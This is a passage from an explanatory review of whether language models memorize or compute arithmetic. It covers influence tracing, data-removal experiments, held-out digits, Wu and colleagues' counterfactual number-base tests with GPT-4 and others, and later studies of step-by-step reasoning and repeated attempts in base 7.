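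However, this method could miss recall of very common facts. A fact such as 7 − 4 = 3 appears in so many documents that removing any one of them would change almost nothing, so each gets a low score even if the model has memorized the fact. The missing answers are therefore weak evidence against recall of such facts. The shared influence across questions is harder to explain by recall, although Ruis and colleagues found that some of it came from how the steps were formatted. They also scored only 2.5 billion tokens of the training text and acknowledge that the decisive documents might lie outside that sample, though they think this is unlikely for such simple arithmetic.

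It is also unclear what influence scores identify. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small models with and without the sentences that supported particular facts. For each fact that only the full model had learned, they examined the ten most influential sentences. In the models trained on Wikipedia, only 19 percent of these sentences mentioned both parts of the fact, such as Paris and France, while 66 percent mentioned just one. If the source of a recalled fact is so often missing from the top ten, not finding a source there for an arithmetic answer proves little on its own. The contrast between 55 and 7.4 percent is more informative because both figures come from the same method.

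Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) checked a different influence method in *MathaMAGICal*, using models that learned arithmetic from scratch. They removed sets of training passages and retrained the models. The predicted and actual effects had a correlation of only about 0.2 over a full training run, but between 0.86 and 0.99 over windows of 100 training steps. The rankings of individual passages also did not carry over to a second run with a different random seed. A list of influential documents may therefore reflect one training run rather than what learning arithmetic generally requires.

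The tracing by Ruis and colleagues also leaves out fine-tuning, the later training on example answers. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) covers that stage and finds that difficult mathematics examples and easy code examples improved reasoning in both domains. When mathematics examples improve code reasoning, or code examples improve mathematical reasoning, the gain cannot come from recalling the same problem.

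### Removing and reweighting examples

Lee and colleagues also deleted whole types of training text. Half of their models' text came from the web and half was synthetic arithmetic in four formats: worked examples, isolated sums such as 412 + 6 = 418, verbal descriptions, and code. The training problems multiplied and then added, but the test reversed the order (take 7, add 45, multiply by 3). The researchers continued training from a checkpoint where the skill was just appearing. With a random eighth of the passages removed, the model answered 148 of 200 test questions correctly. With the isolated sums removed instead, it answered 126 correctly, and with the worked examples removed, it answered none.

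The worked examples were the only text in the format of the test, so the effect of deleting them may come from losing the format rather than the procedure. The result therefore doesn't establish that demonstrations of a procedure matter far more than single facts. Whatever procedure the models learned was also narrow. On single operations, no model got more than 0.5 percent of additions right when an operand had three digits, one digit more than in training.

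Other experiments change how often particular problems appear in training. *Learning the greatest common divisor* (2023) compares models trained on evenly sampled numbers, most of which are large, with models trained on data in which one-digit and six-digit numbers were equally common. On the same test problems, accuracy rose from 61–97 percent, depending on the number base, to 94–99 percent. Training on more small numbers improved accuracy even though the test consisted mostly of large numbers, which had become rarer in training. If accuracy depended on how often each operand appeared in training, it should have fallen.

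Making rare problems more common in training does not always help either. *Transformers know more than they can tell* (2025) tests models on the Collatz sequence, in which even numbers are halved and odd numbers are tripled and then increased by 1. The models struggled with numbers whose binary form ends in a long run of 1s, which are rare under ordinary sampling. When training included these numbers as often as the others, accuracy fell. A milder adjustment left accuracy unchanged for models that read numbers in even bases but reduced it to nearly zero for models that used odd bases. Rarity was evidently not the main reason these numbers were hard.

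Charton and Kempe (2024), in *Emergent properties with repeated examples*, came closest to assigning frequency at random. They repeatedly showed models a small random subset of problems and sampled the rest as usual, and the models learned faster and performed better. But when Lee and colleagues cut the number of distinct problems from 1,500 to 50 and repeated each more often to keep the amount of text equal, error on new problems rose. Both studies compare whole models, so they show that repetition affects learning in general, but not whether it helps more with the repeated numbers than with others.

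### A number with no frequency at all

The most extreme change is to remove a number from the training data. In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) trained models on 10,000 addition and subtraction problems with two to four single-digit operands. Zero was never an operand or a complete answer, though the symbol 0 could appear at the end of an answer such as 10. Every test problem contained zero.

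Four models went through this training. Two were the size of GPT-2 and had been pretrained on web text, one on ordinary text and the other on filtered text. The filter turned most numerals into words and discarded texts with mathematical symbols, which left 45.1 percent of the documents. The third model was the same size but had no language pretraining, and the fourth was much smaller. All four learned the problems without zero, but none generalized to problems with zero. Pretraining on ordinary text, which contains many zeros, made no difference, though Zeng and colleagues note that its numbers were split into tokens differently from those in the arithmetic problems.

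With just 64 problems containing zero in the training set, the model pretrained on filtered text got over 60 percent of the test right, and with 1,024 it got over 90 percent. Language pretraining cut the number of examples needed for a given accuracy by 48.5 percent on average. Recalling whole problems cannot explain the accuracy with 64 examples. About 30,000 different problems of this kind contain zero, and even though short ones recur often, a random 64 would match less than a tenth of a random test.

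The failure with no training examples is not evidence of recall either. Even a general procedure requires the value of each digit, and these models had no example of zero as a quantity. Their mistakes suggest that they calculated correctly but used the wrong value for the held-out digit. In one run, about 75 percent of the wrong answers to problems with 0 as an operand were exactly what one would get by reading 0 as 4 or 5. When the researchers held out 8 instead, 88 percent of such errors matched reading it as 7.

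Both 0 and 9 were hard to generalize to, and in base 8 the hardest digits were 0 and 7. Digits in the middle of the range were easier, perhaps because the model could interpolate between neighboring digits it had learned.

This is an extreme version of the recognition problem that Razeghi and colleagues could not rule out, and it fits Kadlčík and colleagues' finding that imprecise number embeddings cause some arithmetic errors. But accuracy rose steeply over the first few dozen examples, whereas even the rarest operands in the Pile appear millions of times. The experiment shows that a model needs some exposure to a number, but it does not show that millions more occurrences would improve accuracy.

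### Reshuffling the frequencies

Only the results on facts and trivia clearly support recall, and they are not about arithmetic. Three other findings favor learned procedures, though sometimes narrow ones: the same documents influence answers to different questions, training on small operands helps with large ones, and models learn zero quickly. None of these results shows whether GPT-J would have multiplied better by 23 if 23 had been as common as 24.

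To test whether frequency causes the accuracy, researchers would have to train the same model twice with different operand frequencies. They could divide the operands at random into groups A and B, make A common and B rare in the first training corpus, and reverse this in the second. Suppose the numbers in A are easier by $d$ points for reasons such as size, and being common rather than rare adds $f$ points. The accuracy gap between A and B is $d + f$ for the first model and $d - f$ for the second. Half the difference between these gaps is $f$, the effect of frequency alone.

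Simply exchanging 23 and 24 throughout the corpus would not work. The text would then give a day 23 hours and make 12 + 12 equal 23, so the model would learn new names for the same quantities. The researchers would instead have to add or remove true passages, keeping the tokenizer and everything else the same. They could also vary the kind of passage, which would help to explain any effect they found:

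| Explanation of the frequency gap | Extra mentions in ordinary text | Extra solved problems |
|---|---|---|
| Instance recall | No gain | Gain on the problems shown |
| Poorly learned number tokens | Gain on all problems with that number | Gain on all problems with that number |
| Size or roundness alone | No gain | No gain specific to that number |

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this. The closest experiment, in *Convergent Evolution*, does the reverse. It replaces every number in the training text with a random draw from the same distribution, so each number stays as common as before but loses its connection to the surrounding words. The resulting model later learned six- and nine-digit addition markedly more slowly than one trained on the original text. Frequency without meaningful context is therefore not enough to produce the faster learning, but the experiment does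 not test what frequency adds when the context is intact.

*Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) is a precedent for the other half of the design. It trains models on 100,000 random binary strings, with the string of rank $k$ appearing in proportion to $1/k$, so a string's frequency is unrelated to its content. An arithmetic version would need several random seeds for each corpus, since Lee and colleagues' results show how much can change between runs. It would also need problems of medium difficulty, so that very high or very low overall accuracy does not limit the gap.

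## Addition in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16

Only a model's developer can change how often a number appears in its training text, but outsiders can change the number base in a prompt, even for commercial models whose training text is secret. Wu and colleagues tested four such models this way in 2023 and presented the results in June 2024 at NAACL, a conference on computational linguistics. They gave the models 11 tasks, including two-digit addition, each in a familiar and an altered version. Other altered tasks included predicting the output of programs in a variant of Python that counts positions from 1 instead of 0, and placing chords on a guitar with an unusual tuning. Newer models have long since replaced all four, so the scores don't describe current models.

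### A task and its world

Wu and colleagues treat a task as a function $f_w: X \to Y$, which turns an input $x$ into an output $y$ under a set of conditions $w$ that they call a world. For addition, $x$ is a pair of numerals such as 27 and 62, and $w$ includes the number base. In the default world the base is 10 and the output is 89. In a counterfactual world with base 9, the output is 100. The model's answer is

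$$h(f, w, x) = \arg\max_{y'} P_{\mathrm{LM}}\big(y' \mid \mathrm{prompt}_f(f, x),\ \mathrm{prompt}_w(w)\big),$$

which is the answer with the highest probability after a prompt that states both the problem and the base.

An ordinary test varies the input $x$ but not the conditions $w$, so a model may do well because its training text contained the test items. Varying $w$ tests whether a skill carries over to new conditions. In their slides, Wu and colleagues contrast a single procedure, $\mathrm{ADD}_{base}(a, b)$, in which the base is a setting, with separate procedures for base 10, base 9 and so on. A model with the single procedure should do about equally well in every base if the sums are equally hard.

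The study required the altered conditions only to be less common than the default, so they could still appear in the training text. The models had probably seen some base 9 arithmetic. If so, the performance gap between base 10 and a base they had never seen could be larger than the one in the study.

For each of bases 8, 9, 10, 11 and 16, the researchers drew 1,000 random sums of two-digit numerals. In a typical prompt, they told the model that it was a mathematician and that all numbers were in base 11, listed the digits 0123456789A, and asked for 59 + 37. The answer is 95 in base 11, but it would be 96 in base 10 and 90 in base 16. They ran the sums with and without the phrase "Let's think step by step", which leads a model to write out its reasoning. The main test included no solved examples.

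A model might answer wrongly in base 9 because it overlooked the instruction about the base. To detect this, the researchers added a comprehension check of 200 easier questions per base, which ask for the next number after a given one. For example, the number after 78 is 79 in base 10 but 80 in base 9. Half of the questions use the 100 smallest numbers that end in the base's highest digit, so that adding one requires a carry, and the other half use numbers that end in 0, which require no carry.

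### The scores

The models were GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 from OpenAI, Claude 1.3 from Anthropic, and the second-largest version of Google's PaLM 2. These are their scores on the sums, in percent:

| Model | Written steps | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | No | 82.3 | 23.4 | 100.0 | 38.4 | 63.0 |
| GPT-4 | Yes | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | No | 8.3 | 6.6 | 100.0 | 3.8 | 17.7 |
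| GPT-3.5 | Yes | 12.6 | 9.8 | 99.0 | 2.7 | 17.7 |
| Claude | No | 22.3 | 0.2 | 99.8 | 6.6 | 32.4 |
| Claude | Yes | 1.4 | 0.9 | 98.7 | 4.0 | 6.6 |
| PaLM 2 | No | 6.4 | 2.2 | 98.7 | 3.4 | 23.4 |
| PaLM 2 | Yes | 1.1 | 0.6 | 82.2 | 0.5 | 1.2 |

Without written steps, all four models were almost perfect in base 10 and much worse in every other base. GPT-4 did far better than the others but still got fewer than a quarter of the base-9 sums right.

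Writing out steps did not reliably improve accuracy. It raised GPT-4's accuracy in bases 9, 11 and 16 by 11 to 18 points but lowered it in base 8 by 22. Claude lost most of its accuracy in bases 8 and 16, and PaLM 2 lost accuracy even in base 10. Wu and colleagues offer two explanations for the PaLM 2 result. A request to think step by step may imply that an easy problem is hard and so cause mistakes, or the model may have memorized answers that it cannot derive. The second explanation is at least feasible for base 8, which has only 3,136 ordered pairs of two-digit numerals. But a model might also slip into base 10 when it writes out steps and not when it answers directly, and the accuracy figures cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

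### What a model that ignores the base would score

GPT-4's score of 23.4 percent in base 9 is close to what a model would get on a purely random sample if it ignored the instruction and added in base 10. Such a model would be right whenever neither column reaches nine, which is the case for 24.3 percent of all two-digit base-9 sums (45 pairs of units digits times 28 pairs of leading digits, out of 5,184).

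Wu and colleagues filtered out sums that have the same answer in base 10, so a model that ignored the base would score zero. Claude got 2 of 1,000 sums right. GPT-4 got 234 right, which it could not have done using only decimal rules.

The filter also matters to anyone who repeats the test. If the sample had been purely random and GPT-4 had got every sum without a carry right, it would have scored about 42 percent (24.3 percent from the sums without a carry, plus 23.4 percent of the remaining 75.7 percent). A newer model that scored 42 percent on unfiltered base-9 sums might therefore be no better than GPT-4 was in 2023.

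GPT-4's wrong answers could be more informative than its score. A model that knew only decimal rules would nearly always give the base-10 sum, while one that made slips in a general procedure would make other mistakes too. Wu and colleagues published the models' responses with their code, so other researchers can count how many of the 766 errors are base-10 sums.

### Did the models understand the base?

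The scores on the comprehension check, in percent, were:

| Model | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 98.0 | 90.0 | 100.0 | 91.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 96.5 | 77.0 | 100.0 | 56.0 | 95.5 |
| Claude | 64.5 | 47.5 | 100.0 | 41.0 | 77.5 |
| PaLM 2 | 51.5 | 53.5 | 100.0 | 72.0 | 93.5 |

A model that ignores the base loses fewer points on this check than on the sums. The number after 70 is 71 in bases 8 and 9, just as in base 10, so a model that always counted in base 10 would correctly answer every question about a number ending in 0 and score 50 percent. Claude and PaLM 2 scored about 50 percent in base 9. They may therefore have failed the base-9 sums only because they ignored the instruction to use that base, which the check was meant to rule out.

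GPT-4 did much better, answering 180 of the 200 base-9 questions correctly. At most 100 of those were questions ending in 0, so it must have carried correctly in at least 80 of the other 100. Overlooking the base can hardly explain why it got more than three quarters of the sums wrong. But the prompt for the check also included an instruction to count through the few preceding numbers, so the model could work out the answer in writing. GPT-4's 90 percent is therefore better compared with its 38.6 percent on sums with written steps than with its 23.4 percent without them, which still leaves a gap of more than 50 points.

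Some of the clearest gaps between scores on the check and scores on the sums are in bases other than 10. In base 8, GPT-3.5 scored 96.5 percent on the check but never more than 12.6 percent on the sums. In base 16, GPT-4 answered every check question correctly but got at most 74 percent of the sums right.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the checks are heuristic and that an imperfect score leaves some doubt about whether the model understood. They argue that the gaps are often too large for misunderstanding to explain, and that failing the check in base 9 after passing it in base 10 is itself a sign of overfitting to base 10. The first argument holds for GPT-4. The second is less useful, because a model's failure to count in base 9 doesn't show how it adds in base 10.

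Passing the check may also require less understanding than it seems to. Programmers' texts often count in bases 8 and 16, so a model could have learned that 100 follows 77 in base 8 without being able to carry in a sum. A task in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023) tests addition more directly. The model chooses between two worked solutions to a base-9 sum, one correct and the other calculated in base 10 but presented as base 9. It must therefore recognize a correct carry, but it doesn't have to produce an answer.

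### Common bases and close bases

Without written steps, all four models scored higher at addition in both base 8 and base 16 than in either base 9 or base 11. GPT-4 scored 82.3 percent in base 8 and 63.0 percent in base 16, but only 23.4 percent in base 9 and 38.4 percent in base 11. With written steps, the same was true of every model except Claude, which scored below 7 percent in all four bases. One might expect the opposite if the models had adapted their base-10 addition to each new base, since bases 9 and 11 are closest to 10.

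Wu and colleagues call this "a memorization-like effect" and attribute it to how common the bases are. Bases 8 and 16 (octal and hexadecimal) are standard in computing, while hardly anyone uses base 9 or 11. The guitar task showed a similar pattern. GPT-4's accuracy generally fell as the tuning moved further from the standard one, but familiarity can outweigh closeness to the standard tuning. Among the altered tunings, GPT-4 did best on drop-D, a popular alternative among guitarists.

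This resembles the effect that Razeghi and colleagues found for operands, but here the frequency is that of a number base. The evidence is also weaker. The four models' developers do not disclose their training text, so Wu and colleagues could not count how often each base appears in it. Only two of these bases are common, so another property that 8 and 16 share, such as being powers of 2, could explain the result.

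If the ranking is due to how common each base is, more octal text could mean more memorized octal sums or more practice with rules that carry at eight. The second possibility matches the separate procedures in the slides, with a good one for base 10, a fair one for base 8 and a poor one for base 9. Either possibility would produce the observed ranking, but a single procedure that takes the base as a setting would do so only if something else made some bases harder.

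Wu and colleagues argue that an ideal learner would form a general concept of addition and apply it in any base, much as physicists use mathematics to make predictions about universes very different from our own. This is their answer to the objection that the result is trivial because a model will naturally do best at what it has seen most. By their standard, the result measures how far the models fell short of the ideal.

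### Are the sums equally hard?

The gap is evidence of overfitting only if the sums are about equally hard in every base. Wu and colleagues concede that this is debatable, since base 11 has an extra digit symbol and base-9 sums have more digits on average.

Random sums of two-digit numerals have three-digit answers about as often in base 9 (61 percent) as in base 10 (60 percent). But the filter removed sums with the same answer in both bases, and about 81 percent of the remaining base-9 sums have three-digit answers. Every base-9 sum that passes the filter also involves a carry, while about a quarter of random base-10 sums do not. The filter therefore made the base-9 test harder, but it cannot account for the gap, because GPT-4 got all 1,000 base-10 sums right without written steps, and roughly 750 of those must have included a carry.

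Base 8 is the best control for base 9. Sums in the two bases are equally long and carry equally often, the filter affects both in nearly the same way, and translating to base 10 and back takes the same number of steps. GPT-4 scored 82.3 percent in base 8 and 23.4 percent in base 9, so unequal difficulty cannot explain the lower score.

Unlike bases 8 and 9, bases 11 and 16 need letters as digits. Base 11 needs one and base 16 needs six, yet all four models did better in base 16, with and without written steps, which suggests that letters were not the main obstacle. However, part of this advantage may come from easier sums. The filter compares each answer with the base-10 answer, which exists only if neither operand contains a letter, so the base-16 sample may have consisted largely of operands without letters. Of the 100 ordered pairs of digits from 0 to 9, only 6 add up to enough to carry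 in base 16, compared with 36 in base 11.

*Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) raises the same general concern about a related test, attributing failures on altered letter-string puzzles to a specific difficulty with counting. GPT-4 did worst in base 9, however, even though base 9 numbers contain no letters.

### Solved examples in the prompt

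A better prompt might close the gap, and Wu and colleagues agree that no one can ever rule this out. To see how far a more helpful prompt would go, they gave GPT-4 up to 16 solved examples. Each one adds the units digits, states the digit to write and the carry, and then does the same for the next column. GPT-4's accuracy with written steps, in percent, was:

| Solved examples | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
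|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.2 | 38.6 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| 1 | 97.3 | 48.1 | 25.7 | 49.1 |
| 2 | 99.1 | 67.0 | 44.0 | 57.8 |
| 4 | 99.4 | 79.7 | 68.4 | 70.6 |
| 8 | 99.7 | 85.8 | 79.6 | 83.5 |
| 16 | 99.9 | 88.4 | 86.9 | 88.7 |

In base 8, a single example raised GPT-4's accuracy almost to its base-10 level, and with 16 examples it scored 99.9 percent in both bases. A single two-digit addition covers only two pairs of digits, so GPT-4 cannot have learned octal addition from it. It must already have known the octal digit sums or been able to work them out, and the example presumably showed it how to lay out the calculation. Its score of 60.2 percent without examples therefore seriously underestimated what it could do in base 8.

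Accuracy in base 9 improved more slowly, but the final 88.4 percent is still hard to explain if GPT-4 could only add in base 10. If a sum is right only when both columns are right, and column errors are independent, this implies about 94 percent accuracy per column. With enough guidance, GPT-4 could carry out most of a general addition procedure in writing.

Adding one example to the prompt made GPT-4 much less accurate in bases 11 and 16. Wu and colleagues suspect the letter digits are the cause, since only these two of the tested bases have them. GPT-4's accuracy did not exceed its score without examples until the prompt included four examples in base 11 and eight in base 16.

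The researchers conclude that the gains level off towards 16 examples, so more examples would be unlikely to eliminate the gap. This fits base 9 reasonably well, where going from 8 to 16 examples cut the error rate by less than a fifth, from 14.2 to 11.6 percent. In base 11 the same step cut it by 36 percent, about as much as going from 4 to 8 examples had, and in base 16 by 32 percent. Errors in these two bases were still falling steadily when the experiment stopped, and the gap might have become quite small with 64 or 128 examples.

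### Longer numbers

Wu and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on sums of three- and four-digit numbers, with written steps and no solved examples. The table below gives its accuracy in percent. In parentheses is the accuracy per column that would produce each score, which is $a^{1/n}$ for a score of $a$ on sums of $n$-digit numbers. This assumes that a sum is right only when all $n$ columns are, and that errors are independent.

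| Digits | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60.2 (78) | 38.6 (62) | 98.2 (99) | 56.5 (75) | 74.0 (86) |
| 3 | 56.8 (83) | 32.2 (69) | 87.1 (96) | 24.2 (62) | 33.2 (69) |
| 4 | 24.0 (70) | 14.6 (62) | 83.4 (96) | 8.9 (55) | 9.1 (55) |

When the numbers being added went from two digits to four, accuracy fell by 15 percent of its starting value in base 10 and by 60 to 88 percent in the other bases. Wu and colleagues attribute this to memorization. They argue that added complexity should not much hurt a model that has memorized which output goes with which input, but should hurt one that has not.

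GPT-4 cannot have relied on memorized whole sums, because there are far too many pairs of four-digit numbers. It must have calculated nearly all of the 83.4 percent that it got right. Recall would also make accuracy fall steeply rather than slowly with each added digit, because a model could have memorized a much smaller share of the longer sums.

GPT-4 seems to have had reliable rules for base 10 that did not transfer to other bases, which explains the pattern better. A procedure that gets 95.5 percent of columns right will solve about 87 percent of three-digit sums and 83 percent of four-digit sums, almost exactly what GPT-4 scored in base 10. One that gets 62 percent of columns right will solve 38 percent of two-digit sums and 15 percent of four-digit sums, close to GPT-4's scores in base 9. The base-9 scores fall faster as sums get longer because each column is more likely to be wrong.

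Two results depart from this model. In base 10, 95.5 percent accuracy per column would give 91 percent on two-digit sums, but GPT-4 scored 98.2 percent. The extra seven points could come from recall, since there are only 8,100 pairs to memorize, although short sums may be easier for other reasons. In bases 11 and 16, accuracy per column fell as the numbers got longer, so something besides the number of columns was making the problems harder. Letters may be part of the reason, because they break up strings of digits that GPT-4's tokenizer would otherwise keep together. For example, 59 takes one token, but 5A takes two.

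In every base, accuracy fell as the sums got longer, and performance on the familiar and altered versions of other tasks in the study was similarly correlated. Wu and colleagues regard this as a sign that some reasoning transfers. For addition, the correlation is weak evidence, because longer sums are harder by almost any method. GPT-4's improvement in base 9 after a few examples is better evidence of transfer.

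### Would people do worse too?

Most people would struggle to add 27 and 62 in base 9, which the slides list as a likely objection. Wu and colleagues reply with the distinction in linguistics between competence, what a person can do in principle, and performance, what the person does in practice. They expect that people would make mistakes under time pressure but could do well with enough time to reason and revise. They admit it is debatable whether their prompts gave the models a comparable opportunity, but note that a sizeable gap remained even with solved examples, which might count as one.

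They also question why human performance should be the standard. MIT News' *Reasoning skills of large language models are often overestimated* instead compares models with a calculator, which should be equally reliable in every base. By that standard, the models of 2023 clearly failed. But a person who understands column addition can still be slower and less accurate in base 9, so a model's failure to match a calculator does not show that it lacks a general procedure.

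Göbel, Inglis and Bahnmueller (2025), in *The cognitive processing of numerical bases*, found relatively little research on how people handle bases other than 10. In one study they review, about 700 undergraduates took a test on such numbers. About 15 percent consistently misjudged the value of a digit's place, for example by treating the 2 in the hexadecimal number 2A as worth 20 instead of 32. Around a quarter answered as if a number written in a larger base must be larger.

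People can do much better with unfamiliar symbols. Krajcsi and Szabó (2012), in *The Role of Number Notation*, taught students a base-4 system with invented digits and, after a short practice with corrections, asked them whether proposed answers to three-digit sums were right. Excluding 3 of the 22 students, whose error rates were above 20 percent, the error rate was 7 to 10 percent, and it was higher for sums with more carries. Since a guess is right half the time, the remaining students may have failed to work out 15 to 20 percent of the answers. GPT-4 got 11.6 percent of base-9 sums wrong after 16 examples. The tasks differ too much for a ranking, but the human results do not support expecting a competent adder to be nearly perfect in a new base after brief practice.

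Göbel and colleagues suggest that familiar digits are part of the difficulty. Someone who sees 7 + 2 in base 9 has to suppress the answer 9, whereas invented symbols don't bring a decimal answer to mind. A person's errors in base 9 may therefore come from decimal habits that interfere with a sound general method. GPT-4's errors could have a similar origin, but they could also come from decimal-only rules with a partial correction for base 9, and its accuracy alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

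## Other bases when the model writes out its steps

When GPT-4 got a base-9 sum wrong in 2023, a tester could not tell from the answer alone whether the model lacked a general method or had one and made a mistake applying it. Written steps give the tester more evidence, because the tester can check each line. They also change what the test measures, because the model no longer has to combine the digits, the base and the carries inside the network before it produces any text. It can state the carry rule, add one column at a time, and reread each intermediate result.

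Most of these small steps are ordinary base-10 arithmetic. To add 6 and 5 in base 7, a model needs the decimal facts 6 + 5 = 11 and 11 − 7 = 4, but no memorized base-7 sums. A model that has memorized only decimal facts could add correctly in any base this way if it applied the carry rule every time. Success with written steps is therefore good evidence that a model can follow a general procedure in writing, but it reveals little about how the model calculates when it answers directly.

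### Two routes to 146

*Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* studies *forks in the road*, points where a model must commit to one of several reasonable ways to continue. The paper reproduces two attempts at 66 + 50 in base 7 by the same model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama that DeepSeek trained on text from its own larger models. The prompt follows the wording that Wu and colleagues used, including "Let's think step by step".

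On its own, the model added by columns. It got 6 in the units column and 11 in the sevens column, and correctly split 11 into a carry of 1 and a remainder of 4. Those digits make 146, but the model answered 116, which is the base-10 sum of 66 and 50. It may have reverted to the decimal answer, or it may have written the full sevens-column total, 11, in front of the 6. Both mistakes give 116, so the trace does not show which one the model made.

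The model then wrote out a tidier solution for the user. It found the 4 again, wrongly added the carried 1 to itself to get 2, and still concluded that the answer was 116. The digits 2, 4 and 6 cannot make 116, so the written steps did not produce the final answer and are not evidence of how the model calculated it.

For the other attempt, the researchers made the model's reasoning begin with "Okay". This time the model translated the problem into base 10 and back:

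$$66_7 = 6\cdot 7 + 6 = 48, \qquad 50_7 = 5\cdot 7 + 0 = 35,$$
$$48 + 35 = 83 = 1\cdot 49 + 4\cdot 7 + 6 = 146_7.$$

The model then also added by columns, got 146 again, and noted that the results matched. This is a check because a mistake in either method will usually make the answers disagree.

Beyond this example, the DeepSeek models in the study mostly reasoned linearly on arithmetic in unfamiliar bases, without checking their work. Starting with a word such as "Okay" raised their performance by up to 60 percent. An opening word adds no information about base 7, so a low score may reflect how a model happened to begin more than what it can do.

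Translation becomes much less practical as numbers get longer. Adding two ten-digit base-7 numbers by columns takes ten small sums. Translating them to base 10 and back means multiplying digits by powers of 7 up to 7⁹ (40,353,607), then dividing the sum repeatedly by 7. A model that reliably adds long base-7 numbers with written steps is therefore probably working by columns.

### Supplying the rules

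Before models had special training in long reasoning, researchers tried to improve their arithmetic in other bases by adding more help to the prompt. *Learning Representations for Reasoning* (Zhu, 2024) describes hypotheses-to-theories prompting, in which the model first collects rules in words (the induction stage) and then applies them to new problems (the deduction stage). One of the tests was arithmetic in base 16, where useful rules would include digit sums such as 9 + 8 = 11. These are the "unit rules" that Hu and colleagues said even a rule-based model must know. With the rules in the prompt, the model can look up an unfamiliar digit sum instead of recalling it.

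Solved examples can also mislead a model. In *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?*, Zhou, Tao and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 three solved additions before each question in base 9 or 11. One example solves 86 + 57 in base 9 by adding 6 and 7 to get 13 in base 10, dividing by 9 to get a remainder of 4 and a carry of 1, and doing the same with the next column to reach 154.

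The researchers then inserted extra sentences into the examples without changing the answers. Some were irrelevant facts, such as the names of the five oceans. Others were stray calculations such as 5 + 9 = 14, which is true in base 10 but has no place in a base-9 sum. GPT-3.5's accuracy, in percent and averaged over three amounts of added text, was:

| Solved examples | Base 9 | Base 11 |
|---|---|---|
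| Correct steps only | 46.4 | 23.9 |
| With irrelevant facts | 32.1 | 14.5 |
| With misleading calculations | 13.1 | 8.1 |

GPT-3.5's accuracy fell to 6.0 percent in base 9 and 3.6 percent in base 11 when six of the 14 steps were misleading calculations, the largest number tested. The model evidently had no reliable method of its own, since it could then have ignored the misleading steps.

The stray decimal sums hurt performance much more than the facts about oceans did, as one would expect if decimal habits interfere with calculation in other bases. But stray sums also look more like real steps than those facts do, and the model may have imitated them for that reason alone. Inserting stray sums that are correct in base 9 would help separate the two explanations.

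Zhou and colleagues also sampled several answers to each question from GPT-3.5 and kept the most common one. With correct examples, this raised accuracy in base 9 from 46.4 to 61.5 percent, so the model could solve more of these problems than a single attempt suggested.

### Eight reasoning models in base 7

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, ran a larger test of the effect of repeated attempts. They tested eight open models trained to reason in writing: four models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters that DeepSeek distilled from its R1 model, two Qwen3 models, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B. The models added and multiplied numbers of one to ten digits in bases 7 and 10.

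The researchers tested 320 conditions, each a different combination of model, base, operation and length. They used 50 random problems per condition and gave the model 32 independent attempts at each problem. They counted a problem as solved if at least one attempt was correct.

The base-7 addition prompt lists the digits 0 to 6, includes the rule to carry 1 to the next position when a digit sum reaches 7, and instructs the model to think step by step. Giving the digits and the carry rule removes much of the doubt about whether the model understood the base, but it makes the test easier than one in which the model has to work out the carry rule itself.

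In 235 of the 320 conditions, the models solved all 50 problems within 32 attempts. These included all 80 conditions for base-10 addition, even with ten-digit numbers and the smallest model. Base-7 multiplication was the hardest of the four tasks. The models left 40 percent of its problems unsolved on average, and more than half in 33 of its 80 conditions.

The zero and 40 percent results differ in operation as well as base, so the contrast between them does not measure the effect of the base alone. Multiplying two *n*-digit numbers by hand takes *n*² single-digit products, while adding them takes *n* digit sums. Isolating the effect of the base requires comparing bases on the same operation.

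Some individual conditions in base 7 show how much accuracy on a single attempt can leave out. The last column gives the share of problems the model would solve within 32 attempts, $1-(1-p)^{32}$, if every attempt at every problem had the same chance of success $p$, the average success rate on first attempts. All figures are in percent.

| Model | Base-7 task | First attempt | Within 32 attempts | Expected within 32 |
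|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-1.5B | 3-digit addition | 8 | 98 | 93 |
| R1-14B | 6-digit multiplication | 14 | 84 | 99 |
| R1-7B | 4-digit multiplication | 0 | 26 | 0 |
| R1-1.5B | Multiplication, 7 or more digits | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The smallest model's score on three-digit addition rose from 8 percent on the first attempt to 98 percent when any of 32 attempts could be correct. A small chance of success on each attempt is enough to explain this rise. An 8 percent chance would produce at least one correct answer in 32 attempts 93 percent of the time, and a 12 percent chance would do so 98 percent of the time. With only 50 first attempts, the difference between 8 and 12 percent is two problems. The model seems to have had a small chance of success on nearly every sum, which is far from reliable. A user who didn't know the answer would have to find the right one among the 32.

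A model also cannot reach 98 percent by ignoring the base. Only about 14 percent of random three-digit sums in base 7 have the same answer in base 10, and repeated attempts would not raise that share. R1-1.5B's first attempts scored below that level, but it solved 49 of the 50 problems over 32 attempts, so it must have carried at seven in many of its successful attempts.

On six-digit multiplication, R1-14B did better on the first attempt but still left eight problems unsolved after repeated attempts. If it had been equally likely to solve each problem, we would expect fewer than one to remain unsolved, so some problems were evidently much harder for it than others. Liu and colleagues point out that similar accuracy on the first attempt can lead to very different results after many attempts.

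Accuracy can also fall abruptly as numbers get longer. In base 7, R1-7B solved 94 percent of three-digit multiplications but only 26 percent of four-digit ones. A constant error rate per step can produce most of this drop, so the model's method may still work at four digits. Suppose it gets each single-digit product right 76 percent of the time, with independent errors. A three-digit multiplication needs nine of these products, so the model will complete about 8 percent of attempts correctly, enough to solve 94 percent of problems in 32 attempts. A four-digit multiplication needs 16, so it will complete about 1 percent of attempts correctly and solve about a third of the problems, close to the 26 percent it actually solved.

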